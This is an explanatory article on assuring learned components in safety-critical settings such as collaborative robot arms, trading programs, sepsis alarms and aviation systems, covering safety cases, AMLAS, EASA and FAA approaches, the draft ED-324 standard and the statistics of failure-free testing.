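# Assuring learned controllers and decision systems in manufacturing, finance and health diagnostics

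## What assuring a learned system means

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power spent decades developing methods to assure software that people write line by line. Many machines, trading systems and diagnostic tools now also contain learned components, whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing by hand. Most of these are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. The established methods apply only partly to learned components.

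A learned system might control a robot arm that works beside a person at a bench, reading camera images and setting the arm's speed and path many times a second. A trading program might have to sell two million shares by the close of the market, so it splits the order into small pieces and sets the size and timing of each from the latest prices and volumes. A hospital alarm might re-score every patient once an hour for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alert a nurse when the score passes a threshold. Real hospitals run such alarms. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes one called COMPOSER, which draws hourly data from the records of two emergency departments in San Diego and estimates the risk of sepsis within the next four hours. Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch also updates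 its scores hourly, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*.

Unlike all of these, a retinal image reader analyzes one photograph of the back of a patient's eye and reports whether it shows signs of diabetic eye disease, and its task for that patient is then complete.

### Hazard, risk and safety

The basic vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft international standards. Harm is injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system still carries some risk. What is tolerable depends on society's current values. The guide advises drafters to avoid the word "safety" where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet"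 instead of "safety helmet".

A safety function prevents a particular hazard or limits its harm. The moving arm is a hazard, and a scanner that stops it when the worker comes too near performs a safety function. Engineers grade safety functions on a four-step scale of safety integrity levels, based on how rarely they may fail dangerously. A hard limit on order size serves a similar purpose for the trading program. The sepsis alarm is harder to classify because it is meant to limit harm from the disease but also creates hazards of its own. Nurses may come to assume that a patient is safe when the alarm doesn't sound, and doctors may give antibiotics to patients who don't need them.

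### Controllers, loops and trajectories

A controller is a component that repeatedly reads the state of something and chooses an action that changes it. When a system's actions affect the inputs it receives next, the arrangement is a closed loop. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) writes such a loop as four steps:

$$o_t = g(s_t, e_t), \quad \hat{s}_t = h(o_t), \quad u_t = \pi(\hat{s}_t), \quad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t)$$

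For the robot arm, $s_t$ is the true positions of the arm and the worker at time $t$, and $e_t$ represents random features of the surroundings, such as glare. Together they produce a camera image $o_t$. Perception software $h$ turns the image into an estimate $\hat{s}_t$ of the positions, the control policy $\pi$ turns the estimate into a movement $u_t$, and physics turns the movement into a new state. Either $h$ or $\pi$, or both, may be learned. The last equation closes the loop, so a small error in one estimate shifts the arm, which changes the next image, and the network may then receive an image of a scene that its training images never contained.

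A trajectory is the time-ordered record of states, inputs and actions over one run. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a safety property over whole state trajectories $[s_1, \ldots, s_t]$ and notes that such a property usually concerns both the system and its surroundings. For example, whether a vehicle avoids hitting pedestrians depends on their movements as well as its own. Similarly, whether the command "move left at half a metre a second" is safe depends on where the worker's hand is and where it will be a moment later.

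The trading program forms a feedback loop with the market, because its sales push down the next price it reads. Suppose it must never sell more than a tenth of the market's recent volume. If its selling frightens other traders into selling, volume rises, and so does the rate at which the program may sell. Its selling can then accelerate out of control even though every order obeys the rule.

In hospitals, the feedback loop runs through doctors' treatment decisions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a useful alarm can be recorded as false when it predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure and doctors prevent the fall by giving fluids. A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. In the paper's constructed example, a model gives transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival, so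 doctors withhold an artificial lung and the patients die. A model retrained on those deaths puts the chance at zero.

Repeated scoring makes a false alarm more likely even without feedback. Suppose an alarm wrongly flags a patient in 1% of its hourly scores. A five-day stay brings 120 scores, and if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.99^{120}$, or about 70%. (Successive scores for one patient resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower.) Feedback and repetition have little effect on the retinal reader. The next patient's photograph does not depend on the last patient's result, so the reader's error rate on a large, representative set of photographs gives an assessor most of the information needed about its outputs.

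### The conditions a system should work in

Whether data are representative depends on the conditions the system will face, so developers state an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system should work. For the arm, this might be one worker, indoor lighting and parts under five kilograms. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a system and the data it meets in use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces it to three causes: the training data may cover part of the domain thinly, engineers may have trained the system on simulations that differ from reality, or cases that were rare in training may become common, as when a hospital for military veterans installs an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients.

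A system can check whether its input resembles the data it was trained on. COMPOSER marks a patient whose data look unlike its training data as "indeterminate" and withholds the score. But the National Academies caution that such detectors often rely on learned components too, and so make errors as other learned components do.

### Accurate or safe, verified or validated, assured or certified

Accuracy measures how often a system's outputs are right, but safety depends on the consequences of its errors. COMPOSER scores about 0.94 on a standard measure of accuracy, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Boussina and colleagues set its threshold to catch 80% of cases, so it misses one in five. In earlier work, only 20.1% of alerts at that setting were correct. Whether this performance is safe depends on how nurses respond and on what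 else would catch the missed cases. The San Diego study did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as needless antibiotics. A system can also be inaccurate but safe, like a sensor that mistakes coat stands for people and stops the arm each time.

Average error also hides how severe the errors are. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, which favours common cases over rare ones, however harmful errors in the rare ones would be. The National Academies compare the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety standards expect of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, because the first figure counts errors per image and the second counts failures per hour of operation. Counting both per hour would widen the gap, since a camera that takes ten images a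 second produces 36,000 an hour, and a 5% error rate would mean 1,800 misclassified images in that time.

Verification means checking whether the system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking whether it serves its purpose where people use it. If the requirement is that a robot arm stop within 0.3 seconds when a person enters its zone, stopwatch tests can verify it. The system still fails validation if workers habitually reach in so fast that 0.3 seconds is too long.

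Assurance means having evidence that justifies confidence in a system, while certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product meets stated requirements. A firm may have excellent grounds for confidence in a system that nobody certifies. A certificate may also remain valid after the evidence for it no longer applies, for instance after a software update or a move to a factory with different lighting.

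Permission to operate takes a different form in each of the three sectors. Makers of industrial machinery must show that their product meets the legal requirements before they sell it. This process, called conformity assessment, sometimes relies on the maker's own declaration and sometimes on an outside body. Makers of diagnostic software need clinical evidence, such as clinical trials, before they market it. Higher-risk software needs more evidence, and the maker's duties continue after the sale. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), European law already requires device makers to monitor their products in use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, through which it authorises specified changes to a device in advance. Its guidance on managing AI devices over their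 whole life is still a draft. In finance, supervisors license the firm and generally don't approve individual products. They then keep monitoring the firm, including its controls on model risk, which is the potential for loss from wrong or misused model output.

### Is finance safety-critical?

Some definitions of a safety-critical system are broad enough to include a trading program. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA paper by Goodloe, includes systems whose failure could cause "significant property damage", and the National Academies add "other catastrophic consequences" to harm to people and the environment. The publisher of *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues on validating safety-critical systems, lists finance with aviation and healthcare among the high-stakes settings the book serves. A practical argument for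 including a trading program is that it acts fast, in a closed loop, and can do damage before a person intervenes, which is the situation safety engineers know best.

However, "property" in those definitions most naturally means physical property. A bad trade does not destroy anything by itself, and a buyer gains much of what the seller loses. The National Academies list twelve classes of safety-critical system, including robotic control and diagnostic imaging but no financial systems. Money can also compensate for a financial loss in a way it cannot for a lost hand. Finally, investors choose to take financial risk in exchange for return, so finance has no obvious counterpart to a tolerable rate of injuries.

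The case against seems stronger as a reading of the standards, but some of the methods still apply to trading. Limits, monitors and checks on whole trajectories carry over fairly directly because they depend on the structure of the loop. Numerical targets for dangerous failure do not, because they rest on a social judgement about injury that nobody has made about trading losses. A market crash that wipes out pensions or stops payments would make the distinction between injury and financial loss harder to maintain, but that harm comes from the financial system as a whole, and an assessor would have trouble attributing it to one program.

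### What conventional software assurance presupposes

The most explicit version of the conventional method is DO-178C, civil aviation's guideline for airborne software. As Goodloe describes the process, engineers refine written requirements into a specification precise enough to separate right behaviour from wrong. Such a specification requires that if condition $\psi$ holds when the program starts, condition $\varphi$ must hold when it ends. Engineers then trace each requirement through the design to the code and test the code, using structural coverage to measure how much of it the tests exercise.

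The simplest measure, statement coverage, reaches 100% when every statement has run at least once. The most critical aviation software must meet a stricter one, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which also requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. Suppose a hand-written rule stops the arm if a person is within reach and the arm is moving fast. Three tests satisfy MC/DC for this rule, one with both conditions true and one with each condition true alone. The purpose of measuring coverage is to find code that the requirements-based tests never run. When there is such code, either a test is missing or the code does something that nobody asked for.

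The trouble with a neural network begins at the requirements, because the specification of a learned component is in effect its training examples. The National Academies call these examples always incomplete, since no one can collect every possible input. Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird, beyond gigabytes of pictures. For the sepsis alarm, Boussina and colleagues counted a patient as septic when the records showed a blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics and a rise of two points or more on a scale of organ failure. That rule labels patients afterwards, but it doesn't specify what the alarm's score should be before anyone has ordered a culture.

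Traceability fails because no weight corresponds to any requirement. An engineer can point to the line of code that implements the stopping rule, but not to the weights that implement "recognise a hand". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) partly attributes this to non-determinism, meaning that a network may answer the same input differently on different occasions. That seems the wrong diagnosis for most safety applications, where developers freeze the weights before release and the same input gives the same output. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) is a case study that takes a sign-reading network through DO-178C at a middling level of criticality. It treats the trained network itself as the detailed design and links it to the requirements through test data, which keeps the documentation complete but makes the link statistical.

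Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests run, fails most strikingly for neural networks. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function. It performs the same operations on every input, so one retinal photograph runs all the code but doesn't show how the network will handle another. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore yield 100% coverage.

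The exact result depends on which fixed function the neurons use. If it is a smooth curve, the code has no branches, so one test satisfies even MC/DC, according to Cheng, Diehl and colleagues in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017). The popular alternative, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and a programmer can write it as an if-then-else statement in every neuron. Cheng and colleagues call MC/DC intractable for such code because the possible combinations of branches grow exponentially. With 300 neurons there are $2^{300}$, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Strictly, MC/DC requires only that each branch go both ways, not that every combination be tested, and Goodloe considers the comparable goal of activating every neuron easy to reach and not very meaningful. Either way, the coverage figure reflects how someone coded ReLU and has little to do with what the network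 learned. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed four substitute criteria modelled on MC/DC, but five years later the runway-sign study left out structural coverage as unrepresentative.

Conventional testing also assumes that evidence about components, plus integration tests over a limited set of interactions, supports claims about the whole system. Mirto and colleagues list this among the assumptions that break down for AI agents, which are programs that plan and act over many steps. The assumption is also less reliable for the robot arm, which operates in a closed loop. Control engineers have long handled such loops by writing equations for both the controller and the machine. A learned controller can still be written as an equation, but that equation has thousands of terms or more and no evident meaning.

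A neural network can still be assured in some settings, as an aviation example shows. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, started from tables that give the correct advice for every situation on a fixed grid in simplified aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Full-scale tables are too large for current cockpit computers, so networks compress them. The researchers compared the network with the table at every grid point, found agreement on at least 97% of the data in the best designs, and stored the remaining points in a small correction table that overrides the network. The combination matches the original table everywhere on the grid, though the check does not by itself cover the points in between. The method works because engineers could compute the right answer for each situation beforehand, and nobody has such a table for the onset of sepsis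 or for where a worker will reach next.

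## Building the safety argument for a trained component

When nobody can compute the right answer for every situation in advance, evidence about a learned component comes from several sources, such as test scores, records of how engineers gathered the data, and an analysis of the machine around it. None of these alone shows that the system is safe enough. An assurance case, which most engineers call a safety case, is a structured argument that connects such evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require one.

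Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. A goal is a claim, such as "the arm stops before it touches a person". A strategy explains how the author splits a goal into smaller ones, for instance by arguing separately about detecting the person and braking the arm. The author keeps splitting goals until evidence (a "solution" in the notation) can directly support each one that remains. Context boxes give the conditions under which a goal holds, such as the lighting and the number of workers, and assumption boxes record what the author takes for granted. Engineers can reuse an argument's structure as a pattern with blanks to fill in, though Paterson and colleagues warn that reuse is dangerous when the old argument doesn't suit the new system.

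### From a hazard to a tested network

A group at the University of York has turned these ideas into a method for learned components called AMLAS. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out its six stages. Engineers work through the stages alongside development and return to earlier ones when a later stage exposes a problem. In each stage, they produce evidence and finish by filling in one part of the argument.

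Stage one, scoping, starts from the hazards of the whole system and produces a safety requirement for the component that does not mention machine learning. In the York group's example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. For the robot arm, suppose that a hand moves at up to two metres a second and that the protected zone reaches 1.2 metres from the arm. The hand could cross the zone in 0.6 seconds. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, the detector has the remaining 0.3 seconds to report the person. This calculation leaves out computing time and the arm's own movement towards the hand. If a conventional scanner also watched the zone, engineers could set a less demanding requirement for the detector.

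In stage two they translate the requirement into terms that a network can meet and a test can measure, usually a level of performance and the range of conditions over which it must hold. For the pedestrian detector, Hawkins and colleagues require the box drawn around a person to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The evidence from this stage is a validation record showing that a network meeting the translated requirement would also meet the original one.

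A requirement translated this way can easily fail to ensure safety. Suppose the arm's camera takes ten images a second, and the detector can miss a hand in two successive images and still report it in time, but a third miss is dangerous. The requirement and the tests must then cover sequences of images, because misses may not be independent. A glove the same colour as the bench, or glare on the lens, will tend to spoil several images in a row. If a developer requires only that the detector miss a hand in no more than 1% of images, three misses in a row could happen more often than the one time in a million expected if misses were independent.

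Stage three covers the data that take the place of a specification. Engineers write down what the data must contain, such as bare and gloved hands, each type of lighting in the workshop, and people partly hidden by the machine. They then collect separate datasets for development, the developers' own tests and final verification. The evidence is a log of how they collected and labelled the data, and a check of each dataset against the requirements.

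Stage four, training, produces the model, a log of the choices behind it (the type of network, the settings and the rejected alternatives) and the results of the developers' own tests. In stage five, other people verify the model on data that the developers have not seen, and may add mathematical proofs about its behaviour. If the model fails, the team returns to earlier stages. For example, if the detector misses hands in low sun, the team might tighten the requirement and gather more images taken in the late afternoon.

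In stage six, deployment, engineers install the model on the machine's own computer and cameras and test it in realistic scenarios. They also log erroneous behaviour and decide how the rest of the system will tolerate it, for instance with a monitor that stops the arm when the camera image goes dark.

A short argument for the detector might look like this:

- **Goal:** at this bench, with one worker and indoor lighting, the detector reports a person in the zone within 0.3 seconds.
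  - *Assumption:* the hazard analysis set the right zone and the right time. The safety case for the whole machine has to support this.
  - *Strategy:* argue first about the trained model, then about the installed one.
  - **Goal:** the trained model never misses a person in three successive images under the stated conditions.
    - *Evidence:* a reviewed timing analysis that leads from 0.3 seconds to three images.
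    - *Evidence:* counts of gloves, postures and lighting conditions in the data.
    - *Evidence:* an independent team's results on recorded reaches into the zone.
  - **Goal:** the installed detector performs as the tested model did.
    - *Evidence:* a comparison of outputs from the training computer and the machine's computer on the same recordings.
    - *Evidence:* trials at the bench with a dummy hand.

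No number of recordings can establish the "never" in the middle goal, so a real case would state a failure rate instead. How low a rate testing can support is a statistical question. Readers can still use the tree to see where to object. For example, someone who doubts that the recordings resemble a normal working day can point to one line and ask for better evidence.

AMLAS concentrates on offline supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples and then stays fixed. Hawkins and colleagues expect it to help with reinforcement learning too, mainly in setting requirements and managing data. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error from a reward, usually in a simulator. It has no labelled correct action for each input, and its own actions determine which situations it encounters. An assessor can't hold back a labelled test set and count the wrong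 answers, so stages three to five need different evidence.

### Learning assurance in European aviation

Aviation has the most developed rules for certifying trained components. Engineers there grade each function by how serious its failure could be, from design assurance level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). The higher the level, the more evidence the developer needs.

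The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance, meaning planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must then meet its requirements, perform well on new data (generalise) and tolerate disturbances to its inputs (robustness). EASA's process builds on the V-shaped diagram that engineers use for conventional development. The left arm of the V goes down from the aircraft's requirements to the design of each part, and the right arm goes back up through tests at each level. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how EASA adds a second V for data management, model training and model validation, which makes a W.

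Several of EASA's objectives resemble stages of AMLAS. Applicants must define and check the quality of their data, measure performance on independent data, and show that moving the model from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware does not degrade it. EASA also expects explanations that let engineers and certifiers trace the model's behaviour, and others that let a pilot understand its output in time to use it. The most demanding objective is to provide a quantified bound on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than in training. Applicants had no settled way to produce such a bound, and the MLEAP research project looked for practical methods.

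EASA initially accepts only components that are trained offline by supervised learning and include no items at level A or B. A developer cannot claim a lower level on the grounds that the network is a small part of a larger system. EASA already handles applications within those limits case by case, using its concept papers as guidance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises that guidance for setting high-level objectives without explaining how to turn assumptions about operations into evidence about a particular network. For example, a developer may know that an aircraft will land in rain but not know which images of rain the data must contain or how to trace them back to that condition.

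On 10 November 2025 EASA took the first step from guidance to regulation by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07), in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or team up with them, and both supervised and unsupervised learning (the latter finds patterns in data without labels). It leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. Public comments closed in March 2026. In September EASA had still not responded to them, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and a second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

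Meanwhile, EASA's technical guidance moved ahead of its rules. In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) (EASA, 2026). It also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Comments on the draft closed in August. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person also needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system and recover.

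### Learned systems, learning systems and the Collins case

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked from individual projects instead of general rules. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned systems, which developers train and then freeze, from learning systems, which keep changing in service. The FAA can assess a learned system as part of the aircraft's design and assess each retrained version as a new one. A learning system produces new versions faster than anyone can qualify them, so any assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA regards that kind of assurance as a research topic.

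The roadmap also proposes gaining experience where failures matter less. It says level D may be appropriate for small uncrewed aircraft, even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control. Learned controllers could therefore reach small drones well before airliners, where the same failure would require a much higher level.

The worked example is the Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft electronics. It suggests the best altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a small neural network. The function is at level D because a pilot always decides whether to follow its advice. Kyle Ford, an engineer at Collins, told a conference panel that the network added no new capability and that the company chose it to test the certification path. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that, according to Ford, Collins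 worked with the FAA for more than a year and the finished model is frozen.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins submitted a white paper with three kinds of evidence: the network's design and operational design domain, the sources of the training data and the training procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability against the requirements of the advisory function. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness rules. They recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, which the FAA uses to handle novel features one project at a time. The issue paper applies to several of the agency's equipment standards. The network still had to meet the normal assurance requirements, even though it was one part of a larger program.

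In the case that paper describes, the FAA approved a method of showing compliance. This is a real step, because a company now has an agreed answer on what evidence to bring for a trained network. (Cofer, one of the three who describe the case, works for Collins.) The case was also about as easy as such cases get. The older algorithm could presumably supply the right altitude for any test input, as the tables did for the collision-avoidance networks, and a poor suggestion wastes some fuel unless the pilot rejects it. A person detector has no such reference, and nobody reviews its output before the arm acts on it.

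Reliable Robotics, which automates cargo planes, has taken a cautious approach and writes its flight software with conventional algorithms. At a panel covered by Aerospace America's *AI Assurance and the Future of Aviation Operations*, the company's Brandon Suarez called certifying AI "basically a non-starter" for a young company because it has no standards to follow.

### A standard in draft

Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have been preparing the missing standard through a joint committee since 2019. It is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. Both regulators take part, and a common standard would let a developer prepare one body of evidence for both. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, describes the first issue as covering only supervised models that do not adapt in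 service, up to level C. The first ballot on the draft brought about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. At the start of December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is also concerned that the draft emphasises how developers work over how the finished model behaves. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the deployed system, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, its behaviour outside its design domain, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. But the committee's slides describe the draft as performance-based, so the two sides may differ more in emphasis than in principle.

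The FAA's position in this argument seems stronger for learned components. A disciplined process is good indirect evidence for hand-written software because engineers have learned over decades which habits prevent bugs, but nobody has comparable experience of which training habits prevent dangerous networks. Even a perfect log of the person detector's training would not show whether it can detect a grey glove on a grey bench. But assessors still need process records to check whether test data leaked into training, or whether the team tried fifty models and reported the luckiest, because they cannot learn this from measurements alone.

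ED-324, the standard for supervised models, is nearly finished, but it does not cover reinforcement learning. The committee plans a separate report on what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027, and intends to cover it in a second issue of the standard. Because ED-324's scope depends on the training method, it excludes a controller that learned by trial and error in a simulator and was then frozen, even though that controller counts as "learned" under the FAA's distinction. ED-324 could cover a controller trained to copy labelled actions, even if it ran in the same closed loop.

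### The objection from confirmation bias

The crash of a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft gives reason to doubt the assumption, made so far, that writing a safety argument makes engineers more careful. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped during refuelling in flight and ignited on a hot duct. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod shortly before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and they treated the case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and a further 30% unclassified.

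Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, generalised the criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that something is true tend to look for support and discount contrary evidence, a habit known as confirmation bias. An engineer told to argue that a system is safe will do the same. Leveson would have the engineer try to show that the system is unsafe, as hazard analysis has traditionally done. Hawkins and colleagues adopt a definition of a safety case that lends her some support. It requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe", and the word "compelling" makes persuasion an aim for an engineer who should be looking for faults.

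Learned components make the problem worse because their developers have more freedom in choosing the evidence. The detector's team might record 2,000 reaches into the zone and find no dangerous sequence of misses. That result would mean little if all the reaches came from three colleagues with bare arms who knew where the camera was, and the team could end up with such a sample without meaning to cheat.

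Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having operators help write them, and renaming them "risk cases". His figures for open hazards came from a safety case that someone had been required to write, so the document at least left a record, although that record helped only after the crash.

One reply to Leveson is to build the search for faults into the argument. *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), by John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute, presents a method based on defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of a case. Engineers list the defeaters for each step and gain confidence by eliminating them. A defeater may contradict a claim, as when a worker who crouches beneath the bench can reach the arm unseen. It may cast doubt on evidence, as when the people in the test recordings also appear in the training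 images. Or it may show that the claim doesn't follow even though the evidence is sound. For example, workers who learn that the arm always stops for them may start reaching in faster than anyone did in the recordings. This last doubt is easy to overlook in a closed loop, because the recordings were made before people adapted to the machine.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby went further with *Assurance 2.0*, a 2020 manifesto that they have since developed into a fuller method. Each step of the argument should be strong enough that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one, and authors must write down any remaining doubt. They should stop only when they can think of no further defeater that would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby also judge evidence by how well it separates a true claim from a false one. Suppose a safe detector would pass a test on familiar colleagues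 99% of the time and an unsafe one 80% of the time. Passing multiplies the odds that the detector is safe by only $0.99/0.80$, or about 1.2. If a safe detector would pass a test on strangers in work gloves 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20%, passing multiplies the odds by 4.75. Passing the harder test is stronger evidence of safety, even though a safe detector is more likely to fail it, so teams that judge evidence this way have a reason to seek out tests their system might fail.

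This partly answers Leveson's objection, because a blank space for defeaters prompts people to look for doubts in a way that a tree of supporting claims does not. But the people who fill it in may share the blind spots of those who wrote the argument, or may list only the doubts they can dispose of. Listing a doubt also does not ensure that anyone resolves it. Many hazards in the Nimrod case were listed but never resolved, and Haddon-Cave found that its independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had not done its job properly. Defeaters probably help most when they come from people whose standing does not depend on the system's approval, and when the system cannot be approved until every defeater is resolved.

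Another reply is to attach numbers to the argument to expose weak cases. The simplest method is to add up the doubts about each part. The detector's argument depends on one assumption and five pieces of evidence. If an assessor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all six hold is about 74% if they are independent, and could be as low as 70% if they are not. That might usefully surprise a team that felt 95% sure of the whole argument. But the result depends on how finely the author divides the argument. Splitting one piece of evidence into two, each again at 95%, lowers the total even though the argument has only become more explicit. Counting eliminated defeaters has the opposite defect, because adding trivial ones raises the score. A team that has eliminated eight out of ten can add ten trivial ones, dismiss them all and report eighteen out of twenty.

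More elaborate schemes use Bayesian networks or other formal theories of belief. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed a range of them in 2017 and showed that they can give implausible results. They also found that proponents usually relied on an example where the answer looked sensible, rather than on a controlled experiment or a comparison with historical cases. The inputs are also a problem, because the 95% in the detector's argument is an assessor's feeling, and using it in a calculation does not turn it into a measurement. Only the recorded reaches could give that argument a number based on counting.

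## How much failure-free testing can prove

Suppose the person detector's team records 2,000 reaches into the arm's zone, chosen fairly this time, and the detector makes no dangerous error. Let $p$ be the true probability of a dangerous error on one reach. If the reaches are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

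$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The limit for 2,000 reaches is 0.0015, or about one in 670. If a worker reaches into the zone 100 times a day, a dangerous error could still happen as often as about once a week.

The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. The figure is easy to misread as the probability that $p$ lies below the limit.

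For a machine that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of surviving $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so the team needs $T \approx 3/\lambda$ hours without a failure. If the target is one dangerous failure in ten million hours, which is in the range required for the higher safety integrity levels, the test lasts 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. A hundred arms running side by side would need 34 years each.

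Good systems also often fail the test. An arm that just meets the target has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 30 million hours, and one with a tenth of the target failure rate still has a 26% chance.

If one failure occurs, the upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing at most one failure is 5%. The expected number of failures, $m = \lambda T$, then satisfies $e^{-m}(1+m) = 0.05$, which gives $m \approx 4.74$, compared with 3 for a test with no failures. After 30 million hours with one failure, the upper limit is about 1.6 failures in ten million hours, which is above the arm's target. To meet the target, the arm would have to run for about another 17 million hours (2,000 years) without failing again. The team would also have to leave the fault in place throughout, because a repaired arm is a different system.

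### The argument from 1993

Two 1993 papers used this arithmetic to make a general case against relying on tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in ten billion hours, so engineers testing even 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

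Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reasoned in Bayesian terms, which treat probabilities as degrees of belief that evidence updates. Suppose an assessor starts with no view, so that every failure rate seems equally plausible, and then watches the system run for $t$ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another $s$ hours is

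$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the assessor should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To be confident that it will run without failure for a long period, the assessor needs a failure-free record much longer than that period.

The argument has four premises:

- The system stays fixed, so that the first hour of testing still counts at the end.
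- The trials are independent.
- The tests come from the same mix of conditions as real use.
- The assessor has no evidence except the tests.

If the system is fixed, the trials are independent, the tests are realistic and there is no other evidence, the number of trials determines the strongest claim an assessor can make. Demonstrating very high reliability this way takes an impractical number of trials. The first three assumptions mostly help the tester, who can usually claim less without them. Rare-event simulation is an exception, because it deliberately over-samples dangerous conditions and then corrects for doing so. Critics of the argument have more to gain from challenging the assumption that there is no other evidence.

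Butler and Finelli considered a system that improves as engineers find and fix its bugs. For one program, they fitted a trend in which each fix cut the failure probability by about three quarters. On that trend, the program would reach their target failure probability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

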